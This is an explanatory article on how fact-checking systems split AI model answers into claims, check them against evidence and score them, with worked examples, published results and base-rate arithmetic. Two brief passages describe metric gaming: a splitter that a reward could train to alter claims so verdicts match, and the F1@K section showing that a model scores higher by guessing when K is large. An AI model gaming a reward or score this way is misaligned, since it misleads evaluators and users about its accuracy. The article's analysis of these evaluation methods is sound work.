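# Flagging false and unverifiable claims in AI model outputs

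## What counts as a false or an unverifiable claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that can contain false statements and statements that no one can confirm. A claim here is a single statement that something is the case. To check the text, a verifier (a person, a program or a second language model) compares each claim with evidence and flags those that appear false or that the evidence does not settle. These methods and much of their vocabulary grew out of research on fact-checking news and political speech.

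Suppose that somebody asks a chatbot about the Golden Gate Bridge and gets this invented answer:

> The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and its main span was the longest in the world until 1981. It is the most beautiful bridge in the United States. On opening day its chief engineer, Joseph Strauss, privately feared that the cables would not hold. The minutes of a local engineering society, which members can read online, record a vote of thanks to him that June.

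The opening year is right. The claim about the span is false, because the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York took the record in 1964, as any encyclopedia confirms. The claim about beauty is uncheckable because beauty is a matter of taste. Whether Strauss felt fear is a matter of fact, but if he told nobody and wrote nothing down, that claim is also uncheckable, because nobody could obtain evidence that would settle it. A verifier without a password would find nothing about the vote of thanks either, but a member of the society could settle that claim in a minute. It is therefore checkable, but the verifier doesn't have enough evidence at hand.

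Now suppose the user had pasted in a leaflet about the bridge's paintwork and asked for an answer based only on the leaflet. If the leaflet doesn't include an opening date, "opened in 1937" is true but unsupported by the source.

A flagged claim may be false, uncheckable, checkable but unsettled by the evidence at hand, or true but missing from a particular source. A better search can find support for the claim about the minutes, but the model should not have made the claim about Strauss's fear, because no search can verify it.

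Promptfoo's *Unverifiable Claims Plugin*, a test that companies can run on their own chatbots, gives "Paris is in Germany" as an example of a false claim and "Napoleon was happy in 1805" as an example of an unverifiable one. It generates questions that nobody has the data to answer, such as how many customers almost bought something, and a chatbot fails if it replies with a figure. But some of Promptfoo's examples of unverifiable claims can be checked. One is a prediction of the price of Bitcoin on March 15, 2025, which anyone can now look up. Another is that three other employees complained about the same manager, which a personnel department could confirm from its files. A claim that is unverifiable now may become verifiable later, and outsiders can easily assume that no record exists when the record is only private.

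Many systems merge the two conditions. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of misinformation written by models, checks whether a claim is factual and "falsifiable against available evidence". Because this test depends on what evidence is available, it puts the society's minutes in the same class as Strauss's fear. In *Fact-check?* (2026), the verdict "cannot_determine" covers opinions, jokes and predictions as well as real claims for which the verifier found no adequate evidence. A count of these verdicts therefore doesn't show how many would have been resolved by more searching.

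Even "false" has unclear cases. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests programs that detect invented references on 2,526 bibliography entries. Some entries describe a real paper but place it at the wrong conference. Whether that counts as a hallucinated reference is a matter of convention, and conferences have not agreed on one. When the researchers rescored these entries, a different program ranked first.

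### Factuality and groundedness

A claim is factual if it is true, and grounded if the documents given to the model support it, even if it is false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user gives a model a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Paris" is true but ungrounded. In another example from the paper, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Games. That answer matches what the model learned, but it became false when the Paris Games opened.

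Bang and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and to treat factual error as a separate problem. Usage in the field is looser. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists factual error as one kind of hallucination, alongside "faithfulness" errors, such as a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the original article says it approved the vaccine. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, even counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it.

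"Factuality" also has more than one meaning, so two published "factuality" scores may measure quite different things. In *Nomad* (2026), which concerns a system that writes research reports, the term means that the cited sources support the report. If a report gives 15% as revenue growth but the cited page gives it as user growth, that counts as a factuality failure in *Nomad* and a groundedness failure in the terms used above. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measures factuality by whether a Wikipedia page entails the claim, and acknowledges that a model can produce correct claims that the page does not support. Groundedness in a good source is often the only practical stand-in for truth, but it works less well when the source is less complete.

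Groundedness also needs a rule about inference. *RankJudge* (2026) instructs its verifier to accept paraphrase and reasonable inference from several passages, but to mark anything beyond the supplied text as ungrounded. The verifier can only accept a claim or mark it ungrounded, so a claim that contradicts the text gets the same mark as a claim about a subject the text doesn't cover.

### The three verdicts

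Most verifiers choose among three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient to decide. This scheme became standard with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering some of them. In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and for the first two labels recorded the sentences that justified their choice. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

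Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo rather than refuted when given the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer". People can hold two citizenships, and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge. A verdict describes how a claim relates to a body of evidence, so it can change when the evidence changes, even though the claim is no more or less true.

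The wording has hardly changed since. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the prompt tells three language models to answer "Support" or "Contradict" only if the supplied sentences clearly do so, and "Not Enough Evidence" if they establish neither. In *AVeriTeC* (2023), Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos used 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, instead of altered Wikipedia sentences. They added a fourth verdict for claims on which sources conflict and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. They also discarded opinions and predictions before anybody looked for evidence, which keeps most uncheckable claims from being labelled "not enough evidence".

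People find it hard to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't address. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to check a research assistant's claims against scientific abstracts. When a claim contained information absent from the abstract, expert annotators sometimes labelled it a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable, with nearly identical justifications. The test set consisted of claims on which an expert and a model had first disagreed, so labels for ordinary claims are probably more consistent.

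Systems that produce these verdicts mostly work in five steps. They split an answer into claims, select the ones worth checking, find evidence for each, judge the claim against the evidence, and combine the verdicts into a score or a marked-up text. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) treats the judging step as a form of textual entailment, the task of predicting whether one passage supports or refutes another. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built was given ready-made claims, so it only had to find evidence and judge each claim. It ranked documents and then sentences by the words they shared with the claim. It reached the right verdict 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and reached the right verdict with the right evidence 32% of the time. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys the pipelines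 that now use language models.

A large audit shows the value of the third verdict. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They drew 1,000 at random, found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects, and had another model judge up to ten claims from each of those articles against the Wikipedia page. On average, the page supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. A scheme with two verdicts would have reported 31.7% as "not supported", which a hurried reader would have taken for the rate of false claims.

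The model had started from one subject and then written about whatever its own articles linked to. One link from the start, 4% of claims were open; six links away, where the subjects were more obscure, 43% were. The contradicted share never rose above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the problem is coverage, not hallucination. That seems to go too far, because a model probably makes more mistakes on obscure subjects, and the open claims are the ones nobody managed to check. Even if every verdict is right, the false share could be anywhere between 1.2% and 31.7%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, notes that "non-verification is not evidence of falsehood", but it is not evidence of truth either.

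### False alarms, misses and base rates

A verifier raises a false alarm when it flags a true claim, and it has a miss when it leaves a false claim unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and its recall is the share of false claims that it flags.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 40 are false. A verifier that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would catch 36 false claims, miss 4, and flag 48 of the 960 true claims. Of its 84 flags, 36 (43%) would be correct. The other 48 would be 5% of all true claims but 57% of all flags, and people readily confuse these two percentages.

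In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision therefore depends on the material as well as on the verifier. The verifier in the example would perform as follows on other batches of 1,000 claims:

| False claims in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
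|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Overlooking this dependence is the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980. Benchmarks usually contain many more errors than ordinary text does, so a tool with the same error rates would have a larger share of correct flags on a benchmark than in ordinary use. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of the faulty references and 41% of the valid ones. More than half of the references in the test set were faulty, so about 71% of its flags were right. If only 2% of the references were faulty, the same rates would make 4% of its flags right. For Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged 91% of the faulty references and 15% of the valid ones, the figure would be 11%. Most of that improvement comes from the lower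 rate of false alarms, which Kim and colleagues regard as the real limit on using such tools.

The meaning of a published score also depends on whether it describes the claims that should be flagged or the ones that should be accepted. *Beyond fabrication* had a language model judge whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to their cited sources. Its 95% recall was for the traceable numbers. It wrongly accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, so its recall for the numbers it should have flagged was 64%.

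Flags that mean "could not verify" need to be counted separately from flags that mean "false". If a product flagged every claim that Wikipedia did not support, it would flag about 317 claims in 1,000 at the average rates in Saeed and Razniewski's sample, and the evidence would contradict only 12 of them. The label "not verified" would be accurate for all 317, but the label "false" would have no basis for 305 of them.

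### Error rates per claim and per answer

A low error rate per claim can still produce a high error rate per answer. If each of *n* claims has probability *q* of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is 1%, this is about 39% for 50 claims and 87% for 200.

Real errors are correlated. A model that confuses a person with a namesake will get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong together. For a given error rate per claim, this clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. If the errors in the 50-claim answers always came in groups of five, at most one answer in ten would contain any.

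Developers may publish either the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. According to Aigazine, a news site summarizing an OpenAI document, 0.8% of the claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model since superseded, were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. These numbers are second-hand and come from OpenAI's own testing with an AI grader, but a gap of this kind is to be expected.

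False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of true claims, again independently, an answer made up of 50 true claims has a 92% chance of getting at least one flag.

### Who runs the checks

Developers check claims to compare one model with the next. They need a rate over thousands of claims and can tolerate mistakes in single verdicts if these roughly cancel out. Companies that build products on a model have to decide about individual answers, often before the customer sees them, and each false alarm causes a delay or a needless refusal.

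Outside auditors often have no agreed verifier. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature. MiniCheck, a small model built to compare claims with documents, found 28.8% of them unsupported, while a language model acting as judge found 11.0%. The study treats neither figure as authoritative and gives more weight to the 8.7% that both flagged and to the finding that finance had the highest unsupported rate under both. Conferences that screen papers are in a harder position because a wrong flag can keep a paper from being published. The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected papers over confirmed invented references in 2026, and Kim and colleagues note that the conference reported a significant rate of false alarms from its automated checker.

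A reader usually cares about one claim in one answer. Averages are little help in judging that claim, and a flag alone is not much better. The reader needs to see the evidence behind the verdict, or to learn that the verifier found none.

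## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which are false. Judging everything at once also makes small errors easy to overlook. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) compared the two approaches on summaries of news articles. A small model that judged each summary as a whole caught 52% of the ungrounded ones. When it judged claims separately, it caught at least 96%, but the precision of its flags fell from 83% to about 60%. The claim-by-claim system also compared claims with shorter passages of the article and flagged a summary if a single claim failed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

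Suppose that a chatbot gives this invented answer to a question about Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was a lighthouse to the scientists who came after her. In 1911 she won her second Nobel Prize for the mobile X-ray units she had built. Her daughter Irène and her son-in-law Frédéric Joliot studied physics and chemistry in Paris.

The lighthouse is a figure of speech, so no evidence could show it to be true or false. The sentence about the prize contains an error. Curie did win a second Nobel Prize in 1911, but it was for discovering radium and polonium. She did build mobile X-ray units, but that was later, during the First World War. The sentence about her family could mean that Irène and Frédéric each studied both subjects, or that Irène studied physics and Frédéric chemistry.

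A careful splitter (usually a language model with a suitable prompt) would leave out the lighthouse and turn the sentence about the prize into these claims:

- Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911.
- Marie Curie built mobile X-ray units.
- Marie Curie won her 1911 Nobel Prize for building mobile X-ray units.

Only the last claim is false. If the splitter omits it, the verifier finds support for the other two and the error goes unnoticed. The splitter has also replaced "she" with "Marie Curie", a step called decontextualization, because a verifier that receives one claim at a time can't resolve the pronoun.

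### Every atomic fact, or only the checkable ones

FActScore, a 2023 metric for biographies written by models, splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, reuses most of FActScore's splitting prompt for other subjects and searches Google for evidence. Both methods extract everything in the text, which works fairly well for biographies because they consist mostly of names, dates and events.

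*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows that extracting every statement as a claim can unfairly lower the scores of other kinds of writing. One answer in the paper compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. A method that extracts everything treats the comparison as a claim, finds no evidence for it and counts it against the model. The same happens with hypothetical examples. An answer with ten true facts and five such comparisons or examples would score 67% although nothing in it was false, and a model that wrote more plainly would score higher.

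SAFE also tends to count one statement several times. From a remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Elsewhere it extracted "3.2 is a number". A later step removes irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that it removes checkable ones too.

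VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity a reader needs to pick it out. The extraction model is given one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. This context lets it replace pronouns during extraction, whereas SAFE needs a second pass. VeriScore ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories and 2.08 from biographies.

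Song and colleagues showed three raters claim lists that VeriScore and SAFE had produced for texts from eight sources, and asked them to choose the list with more checkable and less uncheckable content. The raters chose VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. This shows that VeriScore is better at selecting checkable claims, as intended, but not that its final verdicts are better.

### Claimify's four stages

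*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft research system that extracts claims in four stages. Given a question and its answer, an ordinary program first splits the answer into sentences. It attaches the five preceding sentences to each one as context, along with the five following sentences for the next stage only.

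In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It can discard the sentence, keep it, or rewrite it to keep only the checkable part. For example, the model removed "mind blowing speeds" from a sentence about how fast neutron stars spin, but kept the figure of up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify runs this stage three times and passes the sentence on if at least two runs find checkable content.

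In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for words whose reference is unclear, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. If a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the context, the model rewrites the sentence to make that meaning clear. Readers would probably not agree about who studied what in the Curie family, so Claimify would label that sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drop all of it. This would discard a claim that a verifier could check, since both readings imply that Irène and Frédéric studied in Paris.

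In the decomposition stage, the model splits the remaining text into claims that can be understood on their own. It puts context it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which words were not in the original sentence.

Dropping ambiguous sentences keeps a verifier from judging a claim that the answer may not have made, but it also leaves some important claims unchecked. Microsoft's blog post about Claimify gives an example from a text on the floods in Derna, Libya. The text reported a United Nations finding that contaminated water had made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether the UN or the writer had drawn the lesson about water management, so it dropped the whole sentence, including the clear claim about illness. Readers could easily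 assume that a sentence with no flag had passed the check, so a product that drops sentences should mark them as unchecked.

### What makes a claim checkable

Researchers describe checkable claims in similar terms. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), which trains a model to attach a confidence to each of its claims, requires a claim to be objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson asked annotators to look for statements that evidence could show to be true or false, and that are specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to seek.

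"Technological progress should be inclusive" can't be checked because it is an opinion. The claim that many archaeological discoveries have changed our understanding of history is too general because it doesn't name any of them. "They will update the policy next year" is ambiguous until someone specifies the people, the policy and the year. Many sentences can be checked only in part. In "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation", a reader can check whether the partnership exists, but the rest is interpretation.

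Attributing an uncheckable statement to someone can make it checkable. A forecast of next year's inflation can't be verified yet, but a reader can check whether economists made it. Claimify therefore kept the claim, from a text about Argentina, that some experts expected annual inflation to double to 300%.

These criteria concern the wording of a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators to consider only whether a statement could in principle be verified, regardless of whether evidence exists. The claim about Joseph Strauss's private fear would probably pass, because its wording is specific. Selection removes opinions, advice and speculation, but claims about unrecorded thoughts can still reach the verifier.

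### How well extraction works

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators, including an author of the paper, marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a checkable claim. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a 2024 method that splits out claims and decontextualizes them in a single prompt. All four methods ran on the same version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

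| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable sentences kept | Uncheckable sentences discarded | Checkable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% |

VeriScore treated 32% of the checkable sentences as uncheckable, compared with 6% for Claimify. SAFE and DnD almost never made this mistake, but only because they extracted claims from nearly every sentence. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, which sort sentences without splitting them into claims, discarded 4% to 6% of the checkable sentences and kept more than 40% of the uncheckable ones.

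The test may favour Claimify. When annotators disagreed, the author's label took precedence, and the instructions to annotators resemble Claimify's selection rule. The coverage scores also leave out every sentence that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, so the table doesn't show how much coverage Claimify loses by dropping them. But the gap between Claimify and VeriScore is probably too large for these choices to explain.

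*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier et al., 2025) provides a rough estimate of how often models call checkable claims uncheckable. The study collected about 87,000 claims in many languages that fact-checking organizations had already investigated, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decide whether each claim contained enough text for somebody to assess its truth. The models rejected about 23%. This is an upper limit, because some rejections were surely right: a fact-checker may have relied on a photograph or a whole speech that the text of the claim leaves out.

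GPT-3.5 classed 60% of the claims in the final collection as opinions in form, although fact-checkers had published verdicts on them. A filter that discarded everything that sounds like an opinion would therefore have removed most of the collection. When GPT-4o judged whether claims were true, it declined to answer for 43% of them. A model can also decline out of caution or because it lacks the relevant knowledge, so this figure doesn't show how many claims it would class as uncheckable. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, declined only 10% but was less accurate.

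Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether claims keep enough context. Earlier studies had asked people whether a claim looked complete, but a claim can look complete and still lack context that affects the verdict. For example, suppose John Smith expressed support for government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles but opposes regulation elsewhere. A verifier may find evidence against the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" even though the original sentence was true. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write a second version of each claim with all the context from the question and answer. They searched for evidence on each version separately and compared the verdicts.

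The two verdicts differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims and 12% to 14% of the other methods' claims. Some of these differences may be due to the search engine, which returns different pages for a longer query. In another 7% to 10% of cases, evidence supported both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" was taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A page about a different Miller who designs buildings would support the short claim, so the verifier would reach the right verdict using evidence about the wrong person.

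### What goes wrong in splitting

Dropping a qualifier can turn a true statement into a false one. Microsoft's post gives the example that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If the splitter keeps only "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", the verifier will find plenty of evidence that the organization works to reduce them and will probably raise a false alarm.

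Pronouns cause false alarms too. Oukelmoun and colleagues name them as the main weakness of their system, because a claim about an unidentified "he" or "it" can appear to contradict a source about someone or something else. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds a program that checks and repairs a splitter's output. In its example, a sentence about Albert Einstein is split into one claim that names him and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". Checking only that every name appears somewhere in the list of claims would miss the unclear "He", because the first claim contains "Einstein". CREDENCE also checks each claim separately and replaces "He" with the name.

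The same program splits claims that still contain two statements, which reduced the share of such claims by 47% to 100%. Tran and colleagues counted these claims with the same grammatical test that triggers the split, so the reduction is weak evidence that verdicts improve. When these rules fail, CREDENCE has the language model repair its own list, but only once, because the model can create new double claims while fixing old ones.

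A splitter can also give a vague phrase a more specific meaning than the text supports. The text about Libya said that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced "similar challenges". Claimify produced six claims from this, including one that Afghanistan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. The writer may not have meant that. If the claim is false, the checker will flag something that the splitter introduced.

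Splitting has no natural end point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists", so they don't score methods on how atomic their claims are.

Very fine splitting causes misses when it removes the connection between facts. Song and colleagues cite a statement that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A splitter might reduce this to the claims that Johnson was impeached and that impeachment is for serious misconduct. A verifier could then support both without considering whether one led to the other. It could miss the false reason for Curie's prize in the same way. Fine splitting can also cause false alarms. Microsoft gives the example of the statement that cars and trucks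 are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. This is true of the two combined, so a splitter that makes the claim separately for cars and for trucks produces at least one false claim.

The splitter may also correct the error that the verifier is supposed to catch. For example, an answer might wrongly attribute Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to her work on X-ray units. A language model trained on the correct information might extract "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize for discovering radium and polonium" instead. The verifier would find ample support for that claim, and the error in the user's answer would go unflagged.

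To prevent this, Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct the splitter to copy each claim exactly as the answer states it, even if it seems implausible, incorrect or contradictory, and not to use outside knowledge. A separate entailment model then compares the claims with the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues do not report how often silent correction occurs without this instruction. The instruction also conflicts with decontextualization, because the prompt asks for standalone sentences and "she won her second Nobel Prize", copied word for word, does not stand alone. This conflict may partly explain the system's trouble with pronouns. A safer rule would let the splitter replace pronouns and add names from the answer but change nothing else.

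The system also extracts at most ten claims from a response. That may be enough for a short summary, but it would leave many claims in a long answer unchecked.

### Fitting the claims to the verifier

The best size for a claim depends partly on the verifier. A small model may need short claims, while a stronger one may do better with a full sentence and its context. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split text into claims that suit a particular verifier, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. They first trained the Llama model on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. In these examples, the larger model identifies causes, dates, attributions and other relationships before it splits a sentence, so that the claims preserve them.

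The splitter was then trained on 2,300 passages that already had correct labels. On each attempt, the verifier judged the resulting claims against Wikipedia, and the splitter received a reward if the combined verdict matched the label. Because this reward alone could train a splitter to alter claims so that the verdict matched, another model graded every claim against a checklist covering missing qualifiers, unclear references and additions that the sentence did not support.

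Magomere and colleagues measured the results with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights supported and unsupported items equally. Averaged over six test settings, the trained splitter scored 71.75%. VeriScore's prompt on the same Llama model scored 69.76%, FActScore's 65.51%, and DyDecomp, an earlier method that learns when to split, about 65.9%. Without training, the new prompt scored about 69.2%, slightly below VeriScore's, so the improvement came from the training. The gain is a modest two points, and the splitter might do less well with a different verifier, because the test used the same one that had supplied the training rewards.

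The splitters differed much more in the number of claims they produced than in their scores. The trained splitter produced an average of 8.1 claims per input, FActScore 22.9 and DyDecomp 1.7. In the sentence-level tests, a passage counted as supported only if all of its claims were. Each extra claim added another chance of a false alarm, which may explain part of FActScore's low result.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves most sentences whole. The system discards sentences with nothing to check, then lists the pairs of entities that each remaining sentence links. In the sentence about Curie's prize, these would include Curie and the prize, the prize and 1911, and the prize and the X-ray units. If the pairs connect all the entities in a single network, with no two entities more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair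 separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence is not enough to judge a pair, the system writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 5,020 sentences from model answers and on two specialist collections. ElementCheck had the best average score across five groups of underlying models. The sentence about Curie's prize would count as simple, so the verifier would check the false reason along with the true date. But it would return one verdict for the whole sentence, so readers could not tell from a flag which part was wrong.

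## Checking claims against evidence found by search

Once each claim can stand on its own, a verifier can look for evidence on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Most systems follow some version of these steps:

1. Write a search query, or use the claim itself as the query.
2. Retrieve results. A search engine usually returns titles, links and snippets, which are short extracts from each page.
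3. Read the results alongside the claim.
4. Stop if they settle the claim or if the search budget has run out. Otherwise, write a new query and return to step 2.
5. Give a verdict.

A model might falsely claim that Marie Curie won her 1911 Nobel Prize for building mobile X-ray units. The query "Marie Curie mobile X-ray units" would return pages about her work in the First World War. These would confirm that she built the units and probably mention her Nobel Prizes, so a careless verifier might accept the claim without searching further. A second query, "why did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize", would return pages saying she won it for discovering radium and polonium, and the verifier would mark the claim "contradicted".

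*SAGE* (2026), a system for grading free-form answers, summarizes what each search found and uses the summary to plan the next search. Other systems run a fixed number of searches, regardless of how clear the first results are.

### From Wikipedia pages to web searches

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked claims against Wikipedia alone instead of searching the web, because they thought claims should be judged against a source that readers trust. A model's FActScore is the share of supported facts in each answer, averaged over the questions it doesn't decline to answer.

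Freelancers first checked the biographies by hand, at about $4 each. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI systems without search, scored 42.5% and 58.3%. Perplexity, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%.

The automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia, puts them in a prompt with the fact, and asks a language model "True or False?" With ChatGPT as the judge, adding the passages lowered the estimate of InstructGPT's score from 82.1%, almost twice the human figure, to 47.6%.

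The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but these scores are totals, in which false alarms and misses cancel out. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a small Llama model combined with a test based on word probabilities, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. The Llama combination made more balanced mistakes, so its totals were closer to the human scores for two of the three systems.

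Checking claims against a fixed page also causes false alarms. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page about the film confirms this, but its page about Flaherty does not, so FActScore counts the fact as unsupported.

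SAFE, from Google DeepMind, avoids this by searching the web. For each fact, a language model sends Google five queries by default, one at a time, and then gives its verdict. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls to the model and the search engine for a single claim.

According to the news site DailyAI, SAFE's verdicts matched 72% of human annotations, SAFE was right in 76% of the cases where they differed, and it cost a twentieth as much as the annotators. The comparison covered about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 79%. These figures are upper limits because they may sometimes have agreed on a wrong verdict.

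DeepMind's researchers described this performance as "superhuman". BTW Media reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, suggested the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Song and colleagues point out that DeepMind tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The annotators of those biographies worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so in some of the cases where they disagreed, SAFE was probably right because it found pages the annotators never saw.

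Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. They gave three annotators full access to the internet, took the majority verdict on each of 786 facts from biographies, and compared three automatic methods with it:

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

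BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page, then searches Google only for the unsupported ones, with one query each. They think SAFE did worse despite its extra searches because repeated queries often return the same pages and a long list of results can distract the verifier. However, everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, which favours BAFE.

VeriScore, also from 2024, searches Google once per claim, using the claim itself as the query, and gives the verifier the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results back every part of it and contradict none. All other claims count as unsupported, including those on which the results conflict.

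Song and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 320 claims against the same search results that VeriScore would use. All three judged 50 of the claims and agreed on 82% of them, so the task is feasible for people. A small Llama model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.84 against the human labels. With a model this small, a research group can run VeriScore on its own hardware instead of prompting OpenAI's models for every step, which cost $1,038 for 400 answers.

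### Scoring an answer with F1@K

FActScore measures only the share of claims that hold up, so a model can get a high score by writing very little. SAFE and VeriScore use a score that also rewards coverage. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *N* the number of unsupported claims, and *K* the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

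recall at *K* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If *S* is 0, the score is 0. Precision and recall here describe the answer, unlike the precision and recall of flags, which describe the verifier.

Suppose an answer has 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and that *K* is 64. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its F1@64 is about 0.70.

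*K* determines how much a longer answer is worth. As long as *S* is below *K*, the score is 2*S* / (*S* + *N* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. In the example, adding any claim with a better than 35% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. If the model added 24 claims and half of them were unsupported, the number of unsupported claims would rise from 10 to 22, but the score would still rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

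With *K* at 20, the original answer would already have full recall and a score of 0.89. Adding another claim would then raise the score only if the claim had more than about an 80% chance of being supported. A model therefore scores better by guessing when *K* is high and by stopping once it has said enough when *K* is low.

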